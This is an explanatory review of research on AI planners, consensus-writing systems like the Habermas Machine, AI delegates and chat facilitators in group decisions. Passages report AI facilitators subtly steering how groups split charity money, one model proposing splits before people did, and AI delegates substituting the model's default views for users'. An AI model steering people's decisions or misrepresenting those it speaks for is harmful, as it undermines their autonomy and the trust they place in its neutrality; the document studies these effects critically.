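A planner that divides resources has more direct power, because players can't refuse the division. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied groups of four who shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner gave every player part of the pool. Players chose how much to return and kept the rest as earnings. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, but the pool couldn't exceed 200 units or recover once it reached zero.

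If the planner hands out all 200 units, the players must return about 143 of them, or 71%, to refill the pool. That leaves the group 57 units to keep each round. Any player can earn more by returning less, but if everyone does so, the pool shrinks.

The researchers first tested hand-written rules that gave each player

*e* = *w* · *R*/*p* + (1 − *w*) · *R* · *c*/Σ*c*,

where *R* is the size of the pool, *p* is the number of players, *c* is what this player returned in the last round, and Σ*c* is what all the players returned. The weight *w* sets how much of the pool they share equally. The rest goes to players in proportion to what they returned. Suppose the pool holds 200 units and the four players last returned 30, 10, 10 and 0:

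| Returned last round | Equal rule (*w* = 1) | Mixed rule (*w* = 0.5) | Proportional rule (*w* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 85 | 120 |
| 10 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 10 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Under the mixed rule, everyone gets 25 units from the half of the pool that the players share equally. The other 100 units are split 60, 20, 20 and 0. (The full pool keeps the arithmetic simple. In the real game these rules handed out everything each round, so returns of 50 would leave only 70 units for the next one. The mixed rule would then give the players 29.75, 15.75, 15.75 and 8.75.)

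The two extreme rules fail for different reasons. With equal shares, a player can return nothing and still get as much as everyone else. With proportional shares, a player who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and are permanently excluded.

Koster and colleagues ran 40 groups under each of the three rules and 40 under a planner trained to maximise the total amount players kept. The games lasted up to 40 rounds. Inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient of players' earnings, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large group earns everything.

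| Rule | Pool survived to round 40 | Players still receiving a share in those games | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | All four | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | All four | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | Never all four | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | All four in more than half | Just over 0.2 |

Players earned about 150% more in total under the learned planner than under the proportional rule, which had the next-highest total of the four. Inequality was lower under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because everybody earned little. The planner's advantage over the proportional rule was that more people were still taking part. It didn't keep the pool going for significantly longer.

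The learned planner shared the pool more equally when it was full and was stricter when it was low. A player who returned nothing typically received nothing for one to five rounds, then got a generous offer. The planner's offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what they had returned before. Koster and colleagues interpret this as coaxing, in which the planner made a generous offer first and the player then gave more back.

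### The formula that players preferred

Koster and colleagues then tried to reproduce this behaviour with their original formula, letting *w* depend on the size of the pool. Using simulated players, they tested many versions and chose the one with the highest total earnings:

*w* = (*R*/200)²².

The exponent looks odd, but it means that the players share the pool equally only when it is almost full. Here is what a player who returned nothing in the last round would receive:

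| Units in the pool | *w* | Share after returning nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Players could return only whole units, so anyone who received less than one unit couldn't contribute. Under this formula, a player who returned nothing stays out until the pool reaches about 169 units. That is harsh, but in the simulations, players readmitted earlier received too little to take a real part in the game.

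In a second experiment, the formula and the learned planner produced similar total earnings, but inequality was lower with the formula. The researchers then retrained the planner on all their data and compared it with the formula again, using 80 groups for each. The planner's groups now earned more in total but were still less equal. In questionnaires after the game, people who had played under the formula rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging contributions. They were also more willing to play under it again.

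It isn't clear how much of this preference was for the formula itself. Before the game, players with the formula read an explanation of how it would divide the pool. The researchers deliberately told players with the learned planner only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Each group also rated only the system it had played with. The higher ratings could come from the explanation, the more equal results or both. Testing the same formula with and without the explanation would help separate these effects.

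The explanation also made the manager sound more generous than its formula did. Players were told that when resources were plentiful, the manager would "tend to give flowers to everyone" (the units in the game were flowers). But with the pool three-quarters full, the formula would give only 0.07 of a flower to a player who had returned nothing. An explanation like this is much easier to check when the manager is a short formula than when it is a neural network.

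Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, apply the same idea to networks in which each person belongs to several overlapping pools. They trained a planner and then reduced its policy to two simpler rules. One rule depends on how many links a person has. It protects poorly connected people from running out of resources, rewards contributions by people with a middling number of links, and limits how much the best-connected can accumulate. In simulations, the learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, and cooperation developed similarly under this rule. But the study had no human players, and its simulated players followed a standard formula for copying successful strategies, so the results suggest rules to test with people but don't show that those rules would work.

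### Training a planner to win votes

A planner can also aim for approval directly. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a planner to win votes against other methods of dividing a common fund. Four players received coins each round and could put some into the fund, which grew by 60% before the planner divided it. One player always received 10 coins, while the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. Each group played ten rounds under one method and ten under another, then voted on which to use for some extra paid rounds.

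The study tested the planner against three rules based on familiar ideas of fairness. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule returns each player's contribution plus its growth. The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the share of their coins that they contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 2 counts for more than giving 5 out of 10. Suppose the richer player gives 5 of 10 coins and each of the other three gives both of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

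| Rule | Richer player receives | Each of the others receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Libertarian | 8.00 | 3.20 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.51 | 5.03 |

Under the last rule, the richer player gets back about half of what they put in. In an earlier experiment with this rule, richer players were less willing to contribute when the others had less, which left a smaller fund for everyone.

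To train the planner, the researchers needed simulated players who could both play and vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of people's votes was how much they received relative to the coins they started with, so the simulated players voted on that basis. An extra coin therefore did five times as much to win over a player who started with 2 coins as one who started with 10.

The planner ended up close to the liberal egalitarian rule, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. New players preferred it overall to all three rules, giving it 66% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian rule, and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, the planner and the liberal egalitarian rule did not reliably differ. The planner also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, former players who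 had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. The referees rewarded poorer players too little for giving generously.

The researchers also trained a second planner with simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this planner paid mainly the three poorer players, which looks like an easy way to win a majority. But with real people, the richer player quickly stopped contributing, and everyone was worse off. Overall, 57% preferred the planner trained on human behaviour. The two planners were about equally popular when everyone started with the same number of coins, so the human data seems to have mattered most when the starting amounts were unequal.

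### Choosing what to maximise

The cooperation rate alone can be a bad score for a planner to maximise. In McKee and colleagues' game, a player with no neighbours can cooperate at no cost, without helping anyone. A planner could therefore score highly by persuading everyone to cut all their links, leaving the group with 100% cooperation and no earnings.

McKee and colleagues' planner instead maximised a combination of the players' money and the quality of its recommendations. Each round, a link between two cooperators earns the pair $0.10 in total, a link between a cooperator and a defector earns $0.05, and a link between two defectors earns nothing. A planner scored on money can therefore score higher by keeping some defectors linked to cooperators, even though those links lose the cooperators money. This may partly explain why it learned to encourage defectors instead of isolating them.

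Total earnings don't reflect who gets the money. In the common-pool game, one player could receive all 200 units, return 143 and keep 57 every round, while the other three got nothing. The total would be the same if four players each received 50 and kept about 14. Groups were more equal under the learned planner than under the proportional rule, but the researchers had not trained it to reduce inequality. In another game, or with other simulated players, it might have learned to raise the total by excluding some players. Anyone who cares about equality would be wise to include it in the planner's score.

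Training a system to win votes lets researchers avoid choosing a theory of fairness, but a majority can still vote for a system that treats a minority badly. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk in the 2022 study and suggest building in protections for minorities. The richer player in their game had some protection because the group needed that player's contributions, but a minority with nothing to withhold would not.

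Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling this method "democratic". They argue that democracy also involves political leadership, organised groups and public debate, in which people may change their minds. A planner trained to win votes largely takes people's preferences as they are. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the planner's designers, agree that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy. In the 2022 study of the planner, its designers also reject "AI government" and present the method as a way to design policies that elected representatives could consider.

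The objection is partly about a label, but it matters for legitimacy. In the closest contest, about 45% of the votes went to the liberal egalitarian rule. Those voters had no chance to argue for it, and nobody gave them a reason to accept the result other than the vote count. Losing voters could make the same complaint even if a planner won every election of this kind.

### What the games leave out

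The simulated players in the 2025 study predicted people's behaviour well, even under the new formula, which was not in their training data. But the game and the kind of participants were the same. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models based on imitation can miss sudden shifts in a whole group's behaviour, such as the jump in telephone use once enough people had a telephone. People may also behave differently if they know their choices will train the planner.

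Playing repeatedly with the planner doesn't seem to weaken its benefit, at least within one session. In their last experiment, Koster and colleagues had groups play three games in a row under either the retrained planner or the proportional rule. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had read exactly how much they could keep without shrinking the pool.

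The games also give the planner an exact record of what everyone contributed, whereas people in a workplace or an online community often disagree about who did what. The participants in both of Koster and colleagues' studies came from the UK and the US. Google DeepMind and its collaborators ran all the experiments described here with learned planners and human players. Tacchetti and colleagues, many of whom worked on those experiments, say that such systems are not ready for real use.

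Players in the common-pool game also had no way to talk, make agreements or punish one another. Koster and colleagues left these out to see whether a planner could sustain cooperation without them. But they also cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose work showed that communities can often organise themselves to manage a shared resource. The experiment compares the planner with other rules imposed from above, so it doesn't show whether the planner would do better than four people who could talk and agree on their own rule.

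## Can an AI write a statement that a divided group will endorse?

An AI often can, at least in groups of about five. The planners in the previous section dealt with people who could not talk to one another. When people can write down their views, an AI can draft a text for them to accept or reject. The best-tested system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which the first section outlined. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In experiments in the UK, groups liked its statements somewhat better than those written by trained amateurs, and were less divided afterwards. It is harder to tell whether the participants had taken in one another's reasons or had only found a text they could all accept.

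### How the Habermas Machine works

The system imitates a caucus mediator, who meets each party privately and then makes a proposal to all of them. In the experiments that *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports, groups of about five people discussed three political questions in an hour, such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. For each question, the procedure was:

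1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, typically about 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, given what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a type of ranked-choice election, and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several finalists.
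5. The participants rank the finalists, and another Schulze election, this time with real votes, selects the group's initial statement.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of this statement. The system uses the critiques to write new candidates, and the participants rank a new set of finalists.
7. Each person chooses between the initial winner and the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and found that the simulated election mattered most. The machine's success therefore depends more on predicting which statements each person will accept than on writing well.

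### Better than an amateur mediator

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. They taught the mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The bonuses could add about half to a mediator's base pay. The other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

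That is a modest lead over motivated beginners. The experiment doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional, who would normally talk with the parties and revise the proposal. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected people's ratings, but the machine's statements still received stronger endorsement when the researchers adjusted for it. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

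The critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people preferred the revised statements only because they had put more work into them, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. People ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't.

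### Less division, and a drift towards the majority

The researchers measured division by asking people, before and after the session, how far they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". Group agreement is the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points, and one that splits three to two scores 20. On average, the score rose by about eight points. One person joining the majority raises a group's score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five groups. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

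Reading other people's views was not enough to produce this convergence. In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement, and agreement didn't change. The effect may come from having a good common text, whether an AI or a person writes it, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

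The researchers also tested whether the statements fairly reflected minority opinions. They used a program that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", then worked out what mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques raised their weight above the minority's proportional share. The weight measures how far a statement leans to one side, not whether it includes the minority's arguments.

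People's own opinions, however, tended to move toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The minority therefore gained influence over the text but, on balance, lost supporters. Those who joined the majority may have heard good arguments, or they may have given way to what looked like the group's view.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen to reflect the wider population who meet to discuss public policy. Two hundred people attended three weekly sessions, without the expert testimony that a real assembly usually includes. Agreement again increased, and on five of the nine questions opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from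 39% to 51%, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

If the machine caused these shifts through a slant in its statements, that would be steering. The researchers checked whether people moved towards whichever side the statements favoured and found no significant relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but a slant that was the same in every group could escape such a test. Every group in the assembly also used the machine, so there is no telling what the same people would have concluded without it. (Deliberate attempts to bias the statements are a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

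### When the winner is the minority's last choice

The weight of 0.36 is an average, so it doesn't protect the minority in any particular group. The voting rule doesn't either. Suppose a group of five has to choose between statements A, B and C. Three people rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The Schulze method starts by comparing the statements in pairs:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
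|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2 |
| A against C | 3 | 2 |
| B against C | 5 | 0 |

A beats both of the others, so it wins. (The method is more complicated when the results go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It then looks at chains of victories from one statement to another, counting each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory.)

But two of the five people rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. If the aim is common ground, B looks better. B also wins a simple count, with two points for each first place and one for each second, by seven points to six.

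Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the Schulze method is the wrong rule for this purpose because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. They propose a condition that gives every group of voters, or coalition, a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition that makes up a share *t* of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 1 − *t* of the possible statements to it. The statements that nobody can block form the "proportional veto core", an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Here is the condition applied to the example:

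| Statement | Coalition | Share of statements they all prefer to it | Must exceed | Can they block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The two | 2/3 (B and C) | 3/5 | Yes |
| B | The three | 1/3 (A) | 2/5 | No |
| C | All five | 1/3 (B) | 0 | Yes |

Only B remains. Being in the minority doesn't let the two people impose their favourite on the others, but they can avoid the statement they like least.

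A language model can write an almost unlimited number of statements, so nobody can list them all. Chooi and colleagues therefore measure a set of statements by how likely the model is to produce one of them, and allow a small margin of error, *ε*. A coalition must now prefer more than 1 − *t* + *ε* of the model's output. Their method for finding a suitable statement is simple:

1. Have the model write a large number of statements.
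2. Pick a voter at random, ask which remaining statement they like least, and delete it.
3. Repeat step 2 until one statement is left.

To see why this works, suppose the model writes ten versions each of A, B and C, and the voters delete 29 of the 30. If they get turns in proportion to their numbers, the two people in the minority make about 12 deletions and the other three about 17. The minority deletes all ten versions of A and two of C. The majority deletes the other eight versions of C and then has to delete nine of B, which leaves one version of B.

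The turns are random, though, so in a sample this small the minority gets fewer than ten deletions about one time in five, and then A wins. A reliable guarantee takes far more statements. For *ε* = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula in Chooi and colleagues' proof gives about 10,800, with almost as many questions to voters. The number doesn't grow with the population, but people won't read thousands of statements to find the worst one, so a model would have to predict their answers. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate the predictions are, as the Habermas Machine's simulated election also does.

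The minority's protection also depends on what the model tends to write. Suppose the example had a fourth statement, a near-copy of A that everyone ranks just below A. The two people would then prefer only half of the statements to A. They need to prefer more than 60% to block it, so they could no longer do so. The three would prefer half of the statements to B and need more than 40%, so they could block B. A would be the only statement left in the core.

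The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method because it is designed to resist this kind of duplication. Chooi and colleagues reply that duplicates can carry useful information. If a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the Schulze method could choose the insult if a slight majority preferred it, whereas their veto rule would let the minority block it. They accept that their rule requires the model's output to be broadly acceptable to the voters. The Schulze method lets the majority overrule the minority, while the veto rule also makes the minority depend on whoever controls the model.

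Chooi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing a statement, using preferences that ChatGPT had generated for imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements far from the core. Asking a language model for a common-ground statement usually worked well, but it worked much less well when the model was poorly matched to the population.

Other researchers would change the writing instead of the vote. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, give each participant a language model that represents their opinion. As the system builds a statement, it scores possible wordings by how likely each model is to produce them, and looks for the text whose lowest score across participants is highest. In tests with simulated participants, the least satisfied participant fared better under this method than under the Habermas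 Machine. Generative social choice, a framework by Fish and colleagues, produces several statements that together represent the population proportionally. The two people in the example could then have their own statement, but the group would have no single text expressing its common ground.

None of these alternatives has evidence from real people like the Habermas Machine's. That evidence comes from its own designers, who repeated their main findings across several groups of UK participants in 2023. They have published their data and code, which makes independent replication easier. The most useful replication would compare different voting rules in real groups and ask the least satisfied members what they thought of the result.

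### Acceptable wording or shared reasons?

A group can endorse a statement without its members having understood one another. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that the Habermas Machine's results don't rule this out. The participants may have reached common ground, or the system may have found wording acceptable enough to all of them. Flechtner calls the result "underdetermined" rather than wrong, because both explanations fit it.

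Political scientists have a measure that might help, the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after a discussion, people rate 20 to 40 considerations, meaning values and arguments that bear on the issue, and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings of the considerations are, and how similar their policy rankings are. Each similarity is a correlation between −1 and 1. The index is

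1 − 2 × (the average gap between the two similarities, over all pairs).

The gap shows whether people who think alike about the issue also want similar policies. Here are three imaginary pairs:

| Pair | Similarity of considerations | Similarity of policy rankings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree about both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Disagree about both | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Want similar policies for unrelated reasons | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

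The second pair gets a perfect score because their disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about the issue. The third pair would look like a success on most measures of consensus. If the Habermas Machine only finds acceptable wording, it should raise group agreement but not this index.

The existing results provide some evidence for each explanation. People changed their positions on the issues, which they would have had no reason to do if they had merely tolerated a vague text. Those who endorsed the final statement more strongly also ended up closer to the original views of others in their group. But in surveys after each discussion, people said their view had moved towards the group's only 30% of the time, while 67% of the time they said the group statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written. So in more than a third of cases, someone said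 the group statement expressed their view better but didn't report moving towards the group. Perhaps the statement put their opinion better than they had, or perhaps it was broad enough to fit several opinions.

Flechtner also points out that general-purpose language models are poor at ranking values and policies coherently. This objection is weaker, because the researchers trained the Habermas Machine's predictor on human rankings, and people vote on the finalists. Giving the index's questionnaire to people before and after they used the machine would be a more direct test.

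### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics object to the goal itself. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI could benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces, and whether it is morally inclusive. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument as saying that Habermas never told people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus, so a machine designed to do that is based on a misreading of the philosopher it is named after. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design narrows what counts as political and gives people a secondary role. Habermas apparently disliked the association too. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes a writer named Ross, who reports that he had not given permission for the name and was "horrified" to hear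 of the project.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground is less demanding than consensus. It consists of things people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. A statement could even record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for a later vote. This is a good defense of the general design. However, the version they tested learned to write whatever people would endorse most, and it typically wrote about what "we believe". Its training didn't specifically reward explaining a disagreement clearly, unless people preferred statements that did so.

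Another objection is that the participants never speak to each other. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who also criticised the vote-winning planner in the previous section, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that isolated people who interact only with a machine aren't deliberating. On this view, people learn to respect opponents and understand what they care about through the friction of a real conversation. The 2024 experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether people trusted or respected one another more afterwards. Sætra also worries that people may examine a statement less critically because they assume a machine is neutral.

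Tessler and colleagues concede much of this. They say that private mediation frees people from social pressure but may fail to build the trust and empathy that come from meeting in person. In surveys, participants usually felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt pushed towards an opinion, but they were describing their experience of the process, not their relations with each other. The loss may matter little to a committee that only needs a text it can approve, but it matters more to neighbours in a long-running dispute, who have to go on living next to each other.

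### Larger groups and higher stakes

The machine's designers are cautious about using it for real decisions. In their 2026 assessment, they identify a possible source of unfairness in each of its three parts. The model that writes the statements avoids exact repeats, but nothing ensures that its candidates represent the full range of opinion. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves, so their simulated votes would count for less than they should. As one remedy, the designers suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings. The voting rule is the easiest part to inspect and change.

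The machine's main attraction is scale, since no human mediator could combine a thousand written opinions. But Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement meant to please so many people might be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether it reflected people's actual opinions. They propose working in stages. A thousand people could form 100 tables of ten, with the people at each table agreeing on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage. The idea is sensible but still needs testing, and an obvious weakness is that the views of a minority spread thinly across the tables could be diluted at each stage and disappear from the final text.

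Participants in these experiments also had little reason to lie. In a real dispute, a participant might exaggerate their opinion to pull the statement towards it, or learn over several rounds which critiques have the most effect. Tessler and colleagues say they don't know how well the process would withstand these tactics, or whether people would take part in good faith when the outcome mattered.

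### Letting an AI deliberate for you

The Habermas Machine still requires people to read, write and vote. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes most of this work by giving each user an AI delegate. The delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It periodically looks for new discussions, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. Delegates can also propose group statements. Each delegate ranks all the proposals, and the site then uses the Schulze method to pick a winner, which can change whenever somebody joins or edits something. Users don't have to be present for these discussions, or even know about most of them.

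Low and colleagues found that the delegates' opinions within a discussion were rather alike. On a similarity scale where 1 is the highest possible score, opinions that delegates wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Delegates with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that the language model's default view often replaced the user's.

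This is consistent with how language models deliberate among themselves. Flechtner reviews 1,320 simulated discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were about as respectful and well reasoned in tone as people, but they started with roughly a third of the diversity of opinion. With the most detailed instructions, their score on the Deliberative Reason Index rose by 0.029, compared with 0.099 for people. In a small pilot, giving the agents contrasting sets of values based on real survey answers made them more diverse than people, but their score still didn't improve. These agents did not represent people they had interviewed, so the results are only indirect evidence about Habermolt.

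Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. Both rated Habermolt's own method as representing the delegates best. But its statements tended to be vague, scoring about 2 out of 5 for whether a policymaker could act on them. A single request to a language model to "be specific" produced more practical statements. Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representing the delegates and being practical. But the evidence depends heavily on the judge. One judge rated the specific statements as representing the delegates better than a basic AI summary in only 26% of cases, and the other did so in 87%.

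The main safeguard is that users can correct what their delegates write. A weekly email shows each user the action most likely to have misrepresented them, with a link for changing it. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose delegates ran on the site ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Correcting a delegate's notes affects only future discussions. Opinions the delegate has already submitted elsewhere stay the same until the user finds and edits each one.

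## Do AI facilitators help people who are talking or disputing in real time?

AI facilitators sometimes help, mostly when something specific is holding the group back. In recent experiments, they helped groups whose members each knew something different, and a chatbot that questioned people privately beforehand led to better-argued discussions. An AI mediator calmed one side of an angry dispute but didn't clearly make a settlement more likely. When people only had to agree on how to divide some money, facilitators didn't significantly increase consensus, although people liked having them and their involvement changed who got the money.

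A facilitator, unlike the Habermas Machine, works while people are talking, so it has to decide when to interrupt as well as what to write.

### Dividing money among charities

In the experiments by Parisi and colleagues, groups of three discussed how to divide a budget among three charities. Each group held three five-minute text discussions under different conditions. The experiments allocated a total of $7,200 in real money, and groups that agreed more had more say over where it went.

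The first study, which 204 people completed, compared three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), each given a short instruction to help the group agree. The second, which 675 people completed in 225 groups, used only Gemini and compared two facilitators with no facilitator. One facilitator summarised the discussion and was instructed not to suggest allocations or introduce its own ideas. The other looked for six common problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and had a strategy for each.

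| Second study, average per discussion | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |

Neither facilitator had a significant effect on consensus. The study was large enough to detect fairly small effects, so a big benefit in this task is unlikely. But there was little room for improvement, since at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. Everyone had the same information about the charities, and nobody stood to gain personally from the choice.

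The researchers also excluded every group in which someone dropped out, which left 79% of recruits in the first study and 85% in the second. Each group tried all the conditions in its study, so the exclusions are unlikely to have favoured one facilitator, but the remaining groups may have been unusually harmonious. Five minutes is very short, and there was no human facilitator for comparison.

### Feeling included

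At the end of the second study, people were significantly more likely to prefer a facilitated discussion to an unfacilitated one. They praised the summaries and questions, and nearly 200 comments mentioned inclusion. Yet the three people in each discussion did not participate more equally with a facilitator, and together they sent about one fewer message. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

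That may be too harsh, because a quiet person can feel included when a facilitator acknowledges their point, even if they don't say any more than before. But people's ratings straight after each discussion don't show that they felt more included either. They rated how far they felt heard at 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either facilitator. They preferred having a facilitator only when they looked back and compared the three discussions. Parisi and colleagues write that people trusted the process more with a facilitator, but they seem to be interpreting these preferences and comments, since the survey had no direct question about trust.

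People who cared more about how the money was allocated were less likely to prefer having no facilitator. This could mean people welcome facilitation more when the stakes are higher, though the study didn't vary the stakes.

AI facilitators can also write far more than the people they are helping. In the first study, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people wrote 116 between them. Claude wrote less than half as much as Gemini, and the people in its groups wrote slightly more, but it was the least popular of the three models. A developer who chose a facilitator by its popularity could end up with one that dominates the discussion.

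### How a neutral facilitator can move money

The most worrying result was that groups gave one charity, the Global Fund for Women, 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. An equal split would give each charity 33%, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an equal share. These drops were not visible in the consensus scores.

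Parisi and colleagues attribute this to facilitators repeating people's proposals, which can make an unusual one seem more important or legitimate. In one discussion from the first study, one person had given 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had given the animal charities 50% each and the orphans nothing, but offered to change. The facilitator repeated both splits and asked whether there was any reason to give the orphans a share. When the first person said that 50% each would be fine too, the facilitator put this split to the group and repeated it until everyone had agreed. The whole process took less than three minutes and made the most extreme split the default.

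This explanation fits the transcript, but it is probably incomplete. The larger shift happened with the facilitator that mostly asked for reasons and checked whether people really agreed, not with the one designed to summarise. Perhaps asking for reasons favours charities whose work is easy to describe, though nobody has tested this. In one discussion without a facilitator, a participant complained that the women's charity was too vague.

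GPT-5 mini influenced another discussion more directly. It offered three splits before anyone had proposed one, and a participant picked one of them. The instructions in the first study didn't forbid this.

The tests for steering were exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not designed the study around them. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 possible comparisons, so a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.003, and the reported value, below 0.001, meets that threshold. But the researchers used an ordinary t-test, which overstates the certainty if it treats three people who have just agreed with one another as three independent results. The shift is probably real, but researchers should predict its direction in advance and test it in a new experiment.

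### When each person knows something different

A facilitator can help more when a group lacks something, such as a full exchange of what its members know. In a "hidden profile" task, each member has only part of the information, and the best option is clear only when they combine it. Groups tend to do badly at this because they spend their time discussing what everybody already knows.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave this kind of task to 414 people in groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Of the ten facts about each candidate, everyone could see four, and each member could see two more that the others couldn't. Each member's initial information favored a different candidate.

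Whenever somebody sent a message, a language model scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to speak, and arguing for an alternative if the group was agreeing too quickly. If the highest-scoring response scored above 70, the facilitator sent it. The facilitator had no access to the facts about the candidates, so it couldn't tell people the answer.

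Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate unanimously, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with one. The success rate was the same when each member had a private facilitator instead.

The result is impressive, but it combines agreement with accuracy, because a group succeeded only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously, but they didn't uncover many more of the hidden facts. Of the six private facts about the best candidate, groups mentioned an average of 1.7 without a facilitator, 1.9 with private facilitators and 2.3 with a shared one. Only groups with a shared facilitator mentioned significantly more than groups without one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last doubter rather than from working out who was best. A general push towards agreement would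 also lead more groups to agree on the wrong candidate, so it would help to know how often facilitated groups did that.

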